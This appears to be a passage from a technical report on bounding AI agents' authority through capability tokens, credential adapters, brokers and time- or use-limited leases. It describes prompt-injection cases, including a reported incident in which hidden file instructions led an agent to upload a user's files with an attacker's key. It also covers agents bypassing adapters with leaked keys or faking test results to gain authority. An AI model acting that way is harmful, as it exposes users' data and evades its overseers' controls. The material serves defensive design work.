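AGENTCAP tokens are less flexible than macaroons in one respect, because the resource has to stay the same when a token is passed on. The release agent could narrow a macaroon for the whole folder to build 512 alone, but it could not do this with its AGENTCAP token. The sub-agent could therefore read every build in the folder unless the policy engine issued it a separate, narrower token.

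The rule also compares each derived token only with its parent. A parent with 20 calls could give three sub-agents 20 calls each, and all three tokens would satisfy the five conditions. The sub-agents could then make 60 calls in total unless the gateway also counts their calls against the parent's budget, which the paper leaves open. Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) treat budget as a loan from the parent in *L3M*, an agent runtime from Amazon. They proved that a whole tree of agents cannot spend more than the budget at its root. The proof covers a single batch of loans, and they note that later loans and repayments need a further argument.

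### What a verifier can check on its own

A signed token can spare the target system a call to the issuer. How much it can check alone depends on the claim:

| Claim | What the verifier needs |
|---|---|
| The signatures are genuine | One public key for Biscuit; the root key for a macaroon; the engine's and delegating agents' public keys for AGENTCAP |
| The action and resource match | The request itself |
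| The token has not expired | A reasonably accurate clock |
| The caller is the named agent | Proof from the caller, such as a signature |
| Some of the call budget remains | A count that includes every earlier use |
| Nobody has revoked the token | A current list, or an answer from a service that has one |

The call budget is awkward because the signed number never changes. A token for one payment still contains the number 1 after the payment has gone through. If a company runs two gateways that keep separate counts, an agent could use the token once at each and pay the bill twice.

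The company could run a single gateway, which then becomes a bottleneck, or have all its gateways check one shared counter before each call. Either way, a call can fail because a central component is down, and offline verification was supposed to remove that dependence. Splitting the limit in advance would help if it were 20 calls, since two gateways could allow ten each, but a limit of one can't be split. For high-stakes actions such as payments, where a limit of one is most useful, the shared counter is probably worth the risk of such failures.

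Spending limits have the same problem. In the travel example from *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, a user gives a coordinating agent a $5,000 trip budget, and the coordinator gives a flight agent $1,500 to reserve tickets. If the flight agent reserves a $1,200 fare with each of two airlines, both can verify offline that their fare is within the limit, but unless they share records, neither will know that the agent has committed $2,400.

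Revocation also needs up-to-date information. In the same example, the user can end every agent's access by revoking the coordinator's token, provided that services check the chain for revoked tokens and refuse any token that depends on one. The paper describes revocation as extremely hard, or even impossible, when verification is purely offline, and it treats the delay of asking a validation service as acceptable in most cases.

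Biscuit uses each block's signature as a revocation identifier. If a verifier's revocation list includes the release agent's block, the verifier can reject every token derived from that block, but it still has to obtain the list. A third-party caveat on a macaroon moves the lookup to the caller. With the scheduler's thirty-second discharge, the log service does not have to contact anyone, but the sub-agent may continue to read for up to thirty seconds after the release stops.

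### Keeping tokens away from the model

A token is a string of characters, so a model that can read it can also copy it into a message, a log or a web address. Macaroons and Biscuits are *bearer* tokens, which means anyone with a copy can use them by default. Several designs therefore keep tokens and keys in software that the model cannot read.

*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* proposes a credential wallet that runs as a separate process. When the agent requests a proof for a service, the wallet applies its own policy and returns only signed or encrypted results, so the private keys never enter the model's context. The paper also recommends that the wallet return the same message for every refusal, because specific messages would let an attacker learn its rules by trial and error.

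L3M builds the restriction into its programming language. When an agent starts, the runtime creates one capability token for each authority in the agent's grant, such as a directory or a network allowance. Every operation that touches files, the network or another outside resource requires a token as an input, so a tool without the right token cannot express the call. Eisenach and colleagues conclude that injected text can change the model's requests but not its permissions. They proved that when a parent agent creates another agent, the new agent's grant never exceeds the parent's. They did not prove that tokens cannot be forged, and rely on the software's build process to prevent forgery.

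*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) keeps capabilities in the runtime's own records. Each capability specifies a resource and a set of rights, and can have an expiry time and a use limit. The runtime checks these records when an operation accesses a resource, so an agent can see a tool's description, or even write a new tool, without gaining authority to use it. When one agent creates another, the new agent can have the same authority as its creator or less.

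Neither L3M nor Agent libOS relies on signatures for these checks, because in each, the same trusted runtime grants and enforces authority. The first capability systems worked similarly. Signatures become useful when an agent has to present its authority to a service on another machine or in another organization. Keeping a signed token out of the model's context makes it harder to steal, but a misled model can still request that the wallet or runtime use it.

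### How widely capability tokens are used

Capability tokens have been available in ordinary software for years. A vendor text on Security Boulevard's *Cloud Series* (2020) advertised macaroons as part of a commercial identity product. In the slide set *Macaroons*, Madden (2024) shows how standard OAuth fields such as scope and expiry can serve as caveats. Madden also lists reasons not to use macaroons: they have no formal standard, and the library that serves as an informal one is quirky and not widely liked.

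Biscuit has a written specification and active developers. Clever Cloud built it into Apache Pulsar, a messaging system, so that many customers could share one installation. The project now belongs to the Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source software. The foundation's *Eclipse Biscuit* lists a main library in Rust, versions for Java, Haskell, Python and JavaScript, and a 6.0.0 release in June 2025. Developers were still contributing code in late November 2026, according to the foundation's activity data, though the foundation classes the project as "incubating".

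Use by AI agents is at an earlier stage. AGENTCAP is a research prototype, although it reduced the success of prompt injection attacks in every benchmark setting its developers tried. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a 2026 paper by Google DeepMind's Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, suggests "Delegation Capability Tokens" based on macaroons or Biscuits. In its example, an agent with access to a Google Drive server gives a sub-agent a token that only allows it to read one project folder. Each later agent in the chain could add more restrictions. The paper also suggests that a sudden drop in an agent's reputation should invalidate its tokens along the whole chain, which would again require shared state. It presents the tokens as an illustration and does not report building or testing them.

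Tomašev and colleagues argue that MCP needs something like this because it offers all-or-nothing access to a tool. The all-or-nothing claim is overstated, since MCP's current authorization rules let a server define separate scopes for reading and writing. But those rules do not give an agent a way to narrow its own token before passing it to a sub-agent.

A larger obstacle is that a capability token works only where something verifies it. Google Drive does not check macaroon caveats, and neither do the release agent's storage and chat services. To use capability tokens with any of these services, the company needs trusted software that checks the token and then makes the call with a credential the service accepts.

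## How does an adapter enforce a role for an agent that holds no credential?

The release agent's last job is to post a status message to a chat service that can't limit a credential to one channel. The company therefore keeps the chat credential in an adapter, which decides on each call whether to use it.

Slack is an example of such coarse permissions. According to Slack's *chat.postMessage method*, a bot needs the `chat:write` permission to send a message. Slack's *chat:write.public scope* describes another permission that also lets an app post in channels it has not joined. Neither permission specifies a channel. A company could create a separate Slack app for the release agent and add it only to the release channel, but the company would then have to maintain an app for every agent with different needs. Channel membership also can't limit what a message contains or how many messages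 the agent sends.

### One status message, from request to post

Suppose build 512 has passed its tests and the release agent has to report it. The call goes like this:

1. The model calls a tool named `post_release_status` with a version number, a result and the number of failed tests. It does not supply a channel, a web address or a credential.
2. The host program sends the call to the adapter with its pod's short-lived Kubernetes token, and the adapter verifies the token. The adapter ignores anything the model writes about its own identity, because an injected instruction could change that text.
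3. The adapter turns the call into a complete request for the chat service, including the channel and the final wording.
4. It checks this request against the agent's role, which allows one post to the release channel per release. The result must be "passed" or "failed", and the other two values must have the right format.
5. It attaches the real chat credential and forwards the request.
6. It records the agent, the task, the operation, the decision and the outcome, and returns a confirmation to the agent.

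The pod token is a credential too, but its audience is the adapter, so the chat service would reject it. Someone who stole it could make only the calls the role allows.

The adapter builds the request before checking it because the check has to cover exactly what the chat service will receive. Silverlock recommends that an adapter freeze the full request, get approval for it and then send that same request. Otherwise a program could change the recipient after the check, which is the gap in AGENTCAP's design. DPoP, an OAuth extension in which the caller signs each request with a private key, doesn't prevent this. As Silverlock points out, its signature covers the request's method and address but not its body, which usually contains the channel and the text.

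Suppose an error message in the build log contains an instruction to post a password to a company-wide channel. The agent cannot do this because the model cannot choose the channel and the tool has no field for free text. Silverlock restricts the nightly finance agent in the same way. An adapter stores the agent's result in a fixed format that allows only a status and numerical totals, and gives the agent an identifier for the result. The posting tool accepts only that identifier and sends the stored result to the finance channel.

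These restrictions prevent the release agent from explaining why a test failed. If the company added a text field for explanations, an injected instruction could lead the agent to put the password there, and the adapter would post it to the release channel. A misled agent could also report that a failed build had passed, unless the adapter checked the result against the build system's own records.

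### Handing over a narrow credential or keeping it

Red Hat designed the credential gateway from the Alice and Carol example to work with many targets, each through its own adapter. It lists five, of which it had built only the S3 adapter:

| Target | What the adapter uses | What enforces the limits | Does the agent receive a credential? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon S3 | A temporary credential with a session policy | AWS | Yes |
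| GitHub | An app token for selected repositories | GitHub | Yes |
| PostgreSQL | A temporary database user with access to certain tables | The database | Yes |
| SSH (remote login) | A signed certificate for certain accounts and hosts | The SSH server | Yes |
| Slack | A filter on API calls | The gateway | No |

The S3, GitHub, PostgreSQL and SSH adapters each give the agent a narrow credential, which the agent then uses to call the target directly. Only the Slack adapter would enforce a role on every call.

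Red Hat advises companies to let the target enforce the limits where it can, because they then have to trust less of their own code. If a bug in the Slack filter let through a post to the wrong channel, Slack would accept the post because the underlying credential allows it. But with the other four adapters, the agent receives a working credential, which it could leak.

A company can avoid this drawback without giving up the target's own checks. Its adapter could request a GitHub token for one repository, keep it from the agent, and use it only for approved calls. GitHub would limit the damage from a bug in the adapter, and a misled agent would have no GitHub token to leak. The company would still have to write and maintain the filter.

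Keeping a credential from an agent does not by itself limit what the agent can do with it. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a proxy for sandboxes, the isolated environments in which agents run code. The proxy matches each outgoing request to a service and replaces the request's authentication header with one containing the real key, while the sandbox contains only a placeholder. This prevents the agent from leaking the key. But if the key allows deleting a database, a proxy that only matches services and inserts keys will also authenticate the agent's request to delete it.

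Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a proxy that also checks the operation. When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on the web, its sandbox has a credential that works only with this proxy. The proxy verifies the credential and inspects each interaction with the code repository, for example to ensure that the agent changes only the configured branch. It then attaches the real GitHub token.

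Anthropic's hosted service for long-running agents also uses a proxy, which fetches users' OAuth tokens from a vault when an agent calls an outside tool. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an earlier design ran the model's code in the same container as its credentials, so an injected instruction could expose them just by getting the model to read its own environment. Narrower tokens would have reduced the risk, but the engineers did not want to assume there were things a model could not do with a limited token, because models keep improving.

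### The proposed broker standard

Kenneth Hartman of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, proposed a common design for such systems in *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026). It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and the IETF has not endorsed it. Hartman submitted it in March 2026, and it was set to expire on September 30. The IETF's page lists only the first version.

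CB4A splits the broker into two services. A policy service decides whether to approve each request and never handles credentials. A second service handles the credentials and acts only on signed approvals. An attacker who broke into the policy service could approve requests but could not read the stored keys.

In Hartman's example, an agent asks to post a weekly summary to Slack. Its signed request names the service, the operation, the channel `#engineering` and a 60-second lifetime, and includes a written justification. The policy service checks the agent's identity, the requested operation and the agent's past behavior, then approves the request, refuses it or sends it to a person. The service must ignore the justification, because a compromised agent could write whatever was most likely to win approval. AGENTCAP, by contrast, uses the model's declared intent in its decision.

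The example also contains a mistake that is easy to make when writing an adapter. It requests the scope `channels:write`, but Slack's documentation lists `chat:write` for this operation. Hartman considers this kind of burden a weakness of proxies, because a proxy must understand the request and response format of every service it covers.

For this and other reasons, Hartman recommends giving the agent a short-lived token wherever the target can issue one. The agent can then call the target directly, without an extra network hop. CB4A uses DPoP to tie the token to the agent's private key, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. If the target does not support DPoP, a proxy checks the agent's signature and attaches the real credential. As a last resort for old systems, the broker can give the agent a long-lived credential and revoke it afterwards, but Hartman advises against this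 for new integrations because the credential stays valid if revocation fails.

Posta (2026), in *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents*, argues that most companies should use the proxy first. DPoP protects a token only if the target checks the signature on every request. GitHub's personal access tokens, ordinary API keys and most OAuth tokens for business software have no such check, so anyone who copies one from an agent can use it. Posta works on a commercial gateway that follows the proxy design, and so has an interest in recommending it. But the argument depends on what target services accept, which a company can verify for the services it uses. For the release agent's chat service, Hartman and Posta would both choose a proxy.

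Posta also explains how an adapter gets a credential that belongs to a user. GitHub will not issue a token for Alice's account until she consents in her browser. The gateway has no token to attach to her agent's first call, so it rejects the call and returns a link. When Alice opens the link and approves access, the gateway stores the resulting tokens under her identity. It attaches her token to her agent's later calls to GitHub, but not to calls that an agent makes for someone else.

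### Can anything enforce the limit?

An administrator can write a limit that no component enforces. The prototype in *Sovereign Execution Broker* tests for this before creating a credential.

The agent first proposes a *contract*, which states the operation, the target, the parameters and any further limits. A separate approval service checks the proposal and signs a certificate that contains the contract, a validity period and a single-use number. The agent's software then sends the certificate and the exact request to the broker, which goes ahead only if all of these conditions hold:

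- The signature is valid, and the request matches the contract.
- The certificate has not expired, and nobody has revoked it.
- The policy is still the version under which the service gave its approval.
- The target has not changed too much since the approval.
- Nobody has used the certificate before.
- Every limit in the contract is enforceable.

The last condition is the unusual one. In symbols, for a contract C on a platform P:

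enforceable(C, P) = for every limit L in C, (P enforces L) or (a mandatory proxy enforces L)

A proxy is mandatory if the call can reach the target only through it. On Kubernetes, an *admission controller*, which can reject a change before the cluster stores it, can do the same job. If neither the platform nor a mandatory component can enforce even one of the limits, the broker refuses the request and does not create a credential.

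In the paper's firewall example, the contract allows port 443 only for the private address range 10.0.0.0/16. AWS can enforce the other limits, but its permissions may not be able to express the port or the address range. The request passes the test only because the broker's proxy compares both values with the contract before forwarding the call, and without the proxy the broker would refuse it.

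The broker combines a narrow, temporary AWS credential with an adapter, the proxy, which keeps and uses the credential so that the agent does not need it. If the credential leaked anyway, its holder could try to call AWS directly and open another port. The design can counter this with an AWS condition that accepts calls only from a particular network endpoint.

The broker also has to prevent the same request from going through twice. Before it creates a credential, it records the certificate's single-use number in a database that rejects duplicates. If the broker crashes when the call may already have reached AWS, it treats the certificate as used and the agent needs a new approval, unless the broker can establish that no change took place.

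The enforceability test is reliable only if the broker's description of each platform is correct. If the description wrongly lists the port as something AWS can restrict, the request will pass the test and nothing will check the port. The broker also cannot check whether an approved change is a good idea, so if the approval service signs a harmful contract, the broker will carry it out.

In its developers' tests, the prototype rejected all 1,000 cases in each of nine scenarios, including reused certificates, mismatched requests and forbidden parameters. This is good evidence that the prototype applies its own rules, but the tests covered only requests that reached the broker or its proxy, not an agent calling AWS directly with another credential.

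### Closing the other routes

An adapter can enforce a role only if the target rejects calls that do not come through the adapter. The broker's paper includes a proof sketch that an agent cannot change production systems without a valid certificate. The sketch assumes that the target rejects direct calls, so a company that deploys the broker has to ensure that it does.

For AWS, the paper proposes organization-wide rules that deny high-risk changes unless they come from the broker or a session it created. Agents' roles allow them only to submit proposals and read information. For Kubernetes, agents have no permission to create, change or delete protected resources. An admission controller also rejects any change to these resources that does not include the number of a certificate in the broker's records.

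A chat service usually can't make this distinction, because it accepts any caller with a valid credential. The company therefore has to keep every usable credential for the service out of the agent's reach. An adapter for PocketOS's staging environment would not have helped, because the agent could call Railway directly with the token it found.

Hartman recommends that the network block direct connections from agents to any service that the broker covers. Companies should also compare each service's logs with the broker's records. If the chat service logs a post that the adapter did not record, someone has bypassed the adapter, although the company learns this only after the post. Silverlock wants the tool layer and the network to enforce limits separately, so that a bug in one does not disable the other's limits. In the finance example, the tool layer rejects the injected request to send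 account data to the payment processor, and the network blocks a direct connection to it.

A call can also go through the proxy without a necessary check, as happened with Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says the agent's virtual machine could connect only to approved domains, including Anthropic's own API. An outside party reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and an attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the key to upload them to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the destination.

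Hiding the user's credentials did not help here, because the attacker had supplied a different one. Anthropic fixed the problem with a proxy that accepts requests to its API only if they carry the session token issued to that virtual machine. An adapter therefore has to reject or replace any credential that arrives in an agent's request. Anthropic also noted that its standard isolation software had worked and that the custom proxy had failed.

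### When an attacker controls the adapter

An adapter that serves many agents collects many credentials in one place. Posta acknowledges that the gateway's database can hold every user's GitHub and Slack tokens, which makes it a valuable target. Hartman rates a compromise of the component that handles credentials as critical, and cites a March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a gateway that stores companies' keys for AI providers. The attackers added a credential-stealing program to LiteLLM's software packages, and Hartman says the wider campaign took more than 300 gigabytes of compressed credentials.

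An attacker who controls an adapter can ignore its roles. The damage then depends on what the stored credentials allow, which is another reason to give an adapter narrow credentials where the target offers them. CB4A's separate policy service helps only partly, because the service that handles credentials must briefly hold the real credential in memory to create a token from it. Hartman requires that service to erase the credential immediately and describes the remaining risk as irreducible.

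Posta's company encrypts the stored tokens and keeps the master key in a separate service. Another component must approve each decryption, so a stolen copy of the database is useless by itself. But the gateway needs the decrypted token to make a call, so an attacker who controls the gateway could still capture tokens as it uses them.

An adapter can also stop working. If it fails closed, as the Sovereign Execution Broker does, its agents can make no changes until someone repairs it. Companies may want an emergency route for people, and both the broker's paper and CB4A provide one. The broker's paper keeps the emergency credentials away from agents, since they would give an agent another way around the adapter.

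### Write access after the agent has finished

GitHub's Agentic Workflows, described in *Under the hood* (2026), use an adapter that makes changes only after the agent has stopped running. The agents do jobs such as sorting bug reports and proposing code changes. GitHub assumes that an agent will try to misuse any access it has, so it keeps the keys for tools and for the language model in separate containers and sends the agent's internet traffic through a firewall.

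The agent can read from GitHub but cannot write to it. When the model calls a tool to create an issue (a bug report or task), a small server checks the form of the call and adds it to a file. Once the agent has finished, a separate job with write permission reads the file. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), last updated in October, sets the order of this job's checks:

1. Each request has the right format.
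2. The number of requests is within the limit for that operation.
3. The job removes dangerous content from the text.
4. Links lead only to approved domains, if the workflow's author has set any.
5. The request is for a permitted repository.
6. References to other items are valid.

The job calls GitHub's API only after that. If the author allows three pull requests (proposed code changes) and the agent asks for four, the job rejects all four. The agent can affect only the repository in which the workflow runs, unless the author lists others.

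GitHub's *Custom Safe Outputs* applies the same design to sending a Slack message, which is very close to the release agent's task. The agent calls a tool named `slack-notify` and supplies only the text. A separate job holds the *webhook*, a secret web address that accepts messages for Slack, and sends the text there, so the agent cannot choose the destination. The sample job does not check the text, however, and GitHub tells authors to validate inputs themselves. To allow only a version number, a result and a count, the company would have to declare those three fields and check them.

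The agent has stopped by the time the changes happen, so it can't respond to a failed post or wait for a reply. GitHub partly works around this with placeholders, which let an agent refer to an issue that doesn't exist yet. The design suits a final status message, but it would not suit an agent that has to change something, look at the result and decide what to do next.

The trusted software can become a confused deputy. GitHub's specification describes a process that holds a GitHub token and searches for a copy of a repository in a folder that the agent can change. A misled agent could plant a configuration file there that falsely identifies another folder as that repository, and the process might then publish that folder's contents. Like Hardy's compiler, the process would be using its own authority on a location that someone else had chosen. To prevent this, the process first consults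 a list of repository locations that GitHub's software prepared in advance, and it checks that the destination is permitted before publishing. The agent may still have written the published content, so GitHub also recommends that people review it.

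## How are leases bounded?

AWS's shortest role session lasts fifteen minutes. Software can easily make two calls a second, or 1,800 in that time. If the release agent needs thirty calls to read the logs of one build, an attacker who steals the credential or injects instructions into the agent could use the other 1,770.

Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, gives the general formula for a credential that keeps working until it expires:

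possible calls after revocation = calls per second × remaining seconds

Parakhin, an engineer at the identity company Okta, points out that an agent's speed matters as much as the lifetime of its credential. Companies chose their usual lifetimes with people in mind. At a hundred calls a second, the same fifteen minutes permits 90,000 calls. To hold the release agent to thirty calls by time alone, the company would need a fifteen-second credential, which neither AWS nor Kubernetes offers.

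### Counting uses

A lease can instead end after a fixed number of calls. Parakhin simulated a sales agent that makes 100 calls per tick, the simulator's unit of time, and whose credential the issuer revokes at the start. The simulation compares four ways for the revocation to take effect:

| What stops the agent | Setting | Calls after revocation |
|---|---|---|
| The credential expires | 60 ticks | 6,000 |
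| The agent checks with the issuer at intervals | Every 23 ticks | 2,400 |
| The issuer notifies the agent | 5-tick network delay | 500 |
| The agent runs out of uses | 50 uses | 50 |

The use limit caps an agent at *n* calls, however fast it makes them, and the issuer refuses any request for more.

All ten runs of each method gave the same result because the simulator was in effect multiplying the settings in the table. The 120-fold gap between expiry and the use limit depends on the choice of 60 ticks and 50 uses. In another of Parakhin's simulations, with slower agents in a bank, the use limit had no such advantage. A limit of 60 uses allowed 32.3 unauthorized operations on average, and a 120-tick lease allowed 29.9. A slow agent can take a long time to use up its calls, and an idle credential with only a use limit never expires.

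It makes sense to set both limits and end the lease at whichever comes first:

possible calls = the smaller of (use limit) and (speed × lifetime)

If a lease is limited to 50 uses and fifteen minutes, an agent that makes two calls a second uses all 50 in 25 seconds, while an agent that makes one call a minute gets 15 before the lease expires.

Smaller use limits require more frequent checks with the issuer. Parakhin estimates that a limit of 50 adds a check to 2 percent of operations, and a limit of 10 adds a check to 10 percent. *SAGA* (2025), a security architecture for agents that contact each other, has a similar quota on requests. An agent must return to a central provider whenever it uses up its quota, and in tests overhead fell sharply as the quota grew. Use limits also need a shared counter, the same requirement that makes AGENTCAP's call budgets awkward.

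A use limit doesn't restrict what each call does. One call can delete a database, and Parakhin notes that an attacker could choose the fifty most damaging operations. To reduce that danger, the lease also has to depend on what the agent is doing at the time.

### One lease for each step

*CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure authority that an agent has but does not need. At each step of a task, it counts the capabilities that the agent could use but the step does not require. The total over all steps is the *capability-step exposure*.

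Take an agent that reads a file, changes a configuration and sends a message. Each step needs one capability. The company could grant all three at the start, grant each one when the agent first needs it and never take it back, or give each step a lease of its own:

| Step | Needed | Unneeded, all granted at the start | Unneeded, grants accumulate | Unneeded, one lease per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
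| 1 | Read | Configure, message (2) | None (0) | None (0) |
| 2 | Configure | Read, message (2) | Read (1) | None (0) |
| 3 | Message | Read, configure (2) | Read, configure (2) | None (0) |
| **Total** | | **6** | **3** | **0** |

Half of the 6 units arise because the agent gets authority too early: it can configure during step 1 and send messages during steps 1 and 2. The other half arise because it keeps authority too long: it can still read during steps 2 and 3 and configure during step 3. Granting each capability on first use removes only the early half. Many systems that advertise "just-in-time" access may still have the late half if they grant permissions only when needed but don't withdraw them until the session ends.

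Yu and colleagues then replayed twelve scripted workflows in storage, communication and cloud operations, each with four to seven steps. They added a fourth policy, full access, which includes capabilities that the task never needs:

| Policy | Mean unneeded authority | Part kept after its last use |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | 117.33 | 13 |
| Whole task granted at the start | 26 | 13 |
| Grants accumulate | 13 | 13 |
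| One lease per step | 0 | 0 |

The averages of 26 and 13 can be calculated without running anything. Every step in these workflows needs one new capability, so a workflow of *T* steps has *T*(*T* − 1) units if the company grants everything at the start, and half that if grants accumulate. The reported averages fit equal numbers of workflows with four, five, six and seven steps, for which accumulating grants give 6, 10, 15 and 21 units, an average of 13. The full-access figure depends on how many unneeded capabilities the researchers put on the list.

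The zero also follows from the design, because the step lease took its permissions from an *oracle*, the same list of each step's needs that the researchers used for scoring. They describe it as an upper bound, not something a company could deploy. Apart from a small separate test with a live model, the study shows that the measure works as intended and how much authority a perfect step lease would remove.

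The workflows also contained no branches, retries or repeated needs. If the release agent found that a log file was cut off, it would have to read the file again, but a lease that ended with the reading step would already have expired.

### Letting an event end the lease

Without an oracle, software needs another sign that a step is over. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a monitor for coding agents that uses events it can observe. Before the task starts, a written contract lists the files the agent may use at first, the files it may request later and the events that end each temporary grant.

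In the running example, an agent must add an optional timeout setting to a program. It can initially access one source file and its tests. When it finds that a second file needs the same change, it requests access, and the monitor gives it a temporary *handle*, a reference that works only for that file and that grant. Once the tests pass, the monitor removes the handle from the agent's list of options and rejects any attempt to reuse it.

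The monitor runs the tests itself and ignores the model's statements that the work is finished or needs more time. Otherwise, a misled agent could keep its access by never declaring the step complete.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that made the same grants at the same points but never withdrew them. Both completed the task in all ten runs. When the agent later tried to read the temporary file again, PORTICO refused every time and the other version allowed it every time. This difference is expected from the two designs, but PORTICO achieves it using test results and workflow events, which a real system has, instead of a list of correct answers.

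Ending access early can reduce task completion. In further trials on real software projects, PORTICO completed 31 of 42 task-model combinations, while the version that did not withdraw access completed all 42. Santos-Grueiro attributes the gap to leases that closed too soon, contracts with no way to reopen them, and models that did not request access again.

An event may also never arrive, since a crashed agent never finishes its task. *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* (Zhu, 2026) therefore gives each task one lease that closes on completion, a timeout, a missed status signal, an overspent budget or a stop command. The timeout is a fallback for when the better signals fail. Zhu has built a prototype but reports only small-sample tests.

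User approvals also need to expire. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) traces how persistent agents store a user's approval, which later actions they allow without asking, and how long the approval stays usable. If an agent can keep using an "always allow" click to get new credentials, the user has given it standing authority, even if every credential lasts only a few minutes.

### A child's lease cannot outlast its parent's

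Delegation could undo all these limits if a sub-agent's lease ran longer than the lease it came from. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, states the rule that prevents this:

child's time to live ≤ parent's time to live

The rule applies to each capability separately. If the release agent may read logs until 14:10 and post until 14:15, its sub-agent's read access must end by 14:10. For every action, Tallam's policy engine first deletes expired capabilities from each agent's set and then intersects the sets along the delegation chain. A badly written policy therefore cannot allow the use of an expired capability, because the engine has removed it before applying the policy.

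AGENTCAP has the same rule for whole tokens, and the macaroon's chain of signatures enforces it too. Tallam adds that every lifetime must be finite, and that a long job gets a series of renewals, each of which appears in the audit record. With ten-minute leases, a two-hour job needs one initial grant and eleven renewals. An investigator can later see who extended the agent's authority and when, which a single two-hour grant would not show.

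Renewing an agent's lease does not extend the leases delegated from it. Suppose the sub-agent's lease ends at 14:05 and the issuer extends the release agent's lease to 14:20. The sub-agent still loses access at 14:05 unless someone delegates to it again. This can interrupt the sub-agent halfway through a file, but it prevents one renewal at the top of the chain from extending the access of forgotten agents.

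A finite lifetime can still be too long to be useful, as Kubernetes' 136-year maximum shows, so the operator still has to choose a sensible limit. Tallam tested the core of the policy engine and found that delegated authority stayed within its limits on every trial, but did not evaluate a full system with live agents.

### Charging for authority by the minute

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes making leases shorter and more expensive to hold when they grant more powerful authority. The paper illustrates this design with a simulated example but does not evaluate it.

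An agent starts with a small *baseline* of free authority, such as reading public bug reports. It can request more within an *envelope* that its owner sets in advance. Each addition is a lease, and its longest duration is 60 minutes divided by a weight for the power of the operation:

| Operation | Weight | Longest lease | Calls possible at two a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 1 | 60 minutes | 7,200 |
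| Write | 3 | 20 minutes | 2,400 |
| Administer (change settings or permissions) | 9 | 6 minutes 40 seconds | 800 |

The last column, which is not part of the proposal, shows that these leases are still long for software. Parkinson and colleagues limit them further with a budget. The agent pays for every minute that it holds extra authority, whether or not it uses it:

cost per minute = closeness factor × sum of (weight × repetition factor)

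The closeness factor rises as an agent's session nears a forbidden combination. The main combination is text from untrusted sources, sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change something. An agent with all three could read an injected instruction, find private data and publish it. If φ is the share of the combination that the session already has, the factor is 1 / (1 − φ), which is 1.5 with one part and 3 with two. The issuer always refuses the third part.

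The higher factor applies to all the extra authority the agent has, including what it got earlier at a lower price, so an agent can't lower the total price by assembling a dangerous combination in small pieces. The session still counts as holding each part of the combination after its lease ends, because private data stays in the model's context after the permission to read it expires. The repetition factor rises with each request, including refused ones, and falls back over time.

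In the example, an agent has to fix a failing build in a public code repository. The budget holds up to 600 units and refills at 5 units a minute. The agent's baseline already includes untrusted bug reports, so reading the code uses 1.5 units a minute. Write access adds a second part of the forbidden combination and raises the total to about 14 units a minute. The agent reads for six minutes, writes for six and then returns both leases, using 93 units. Requesting both leases for twenty minutes at the start would have used 240.

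Later, in a new session, the same agent is summarizing bug reports, one of which contains an instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent requests one private repository a minute and gets eight before the budget can't support a ninth. The owner then sees a single request that grows to cover 22 private repositories, though the task should be a simple summary. About ten minutes later the budget runs out, and the issuer withdraws all eight leases more than forty minutes before they would have expired. Both attempts to publish fail because they would complete the forbidden combination.

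The ban on the combination kept the code from getting out. The budget did less, because the agent had each repository for 11 to 18 minutes, which is plenty of time to copy it into its context. Parkinson and colleagues accept that their budget limits exposure but not harm, and they recommend a ban or a separate approval for any action that can't be undone.

The main hope behind the proposal is that the agent's model, which can see the prices, will choose plans that use fewer units. Nobody knows yet whether models will do this, and they might instead ignore the prices or save units by leaving the task unfinished. The budget and the ban apply whatever the model does, but only if every credential goes through the issuer. An agent that found a forgotten key, like the one at PocketOS, could use it without spending any units.

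An attacker could also deliberately use up the budget to block legitimate work. Some legitimate jobs, such as moving private code into a public repository, need the forbidden combination, so the owner would have to approve an exception.

### Agents that change during a lease

The agent using a lease may, after a while, be quite different from the one the user approved, because long-running agents save notes that they later treat as instructions, load new tools and start sub-agents. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) formalizes two separate limits for this situation.

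The first is a fixed *ceiling* on what the agent may ever do under the grant. Its active authority can move below the ceiling:

active authority = proposed authority ∩ ceiling

An agent's permissions can always be reduced, but adding to them requires evidence, such as passing tests. Suppose the ceiling lets a coding agent read files, edit them and run tests, and the agent starts with permission only to read files and run tests. Good test results could allow it to edit files too. Deploying to customers would still need a new grant from the user, however many tests passed, because the ceiling doesn't include deployment.

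The agent often produces the evidence used to raise its authority. If a misled agent can fake every test result, it can raise its authority to the ceiling, so Zhang and Zhang treat the ceiling as the real security limit. A lower limit would require evidence the agent can't create, such as a person's signature or an outside evaluation.

The second limit is a list of changes that can happen without suspending the grant. If the agent loads a type of tool that isn't on the list, or its operator switches to another company's model, the monitor suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if that action is well below the ceiling. A change in the work can count too. An agent that goes from testing code to publishing it has the same model and tools, but its mistakes now have larger consequences.

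Zhang and Zhang's leases count protected actions, meaning those that the monitor controls, not minutes. A lease for twenty actions ends after the twentieth, whether the agent takes ten seconds or a week. They chose a count for mathematical convenience, because a single number makes leases easy to compare, and they note that a real system could add a clock. It probably should, because an agent that has used five of its twenty actions and then sits idle for a month still has fifteen left, and their definition even permits an unlimited count.

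The paper proves that changes to the agent cannot take its effects beyond the ceiling, as long as the monitor controls every protected action and has an accurate enough view of what the agent can do. It also shows how the guarantee fails without that view. If the agent's software loads a network tool without notifying the monitor, a permitted test run could send its output to an outside server, and the agent could repeat this without limit. The paper contains no measurements, so it is unclear how often real agents change in ways their monitors miss.

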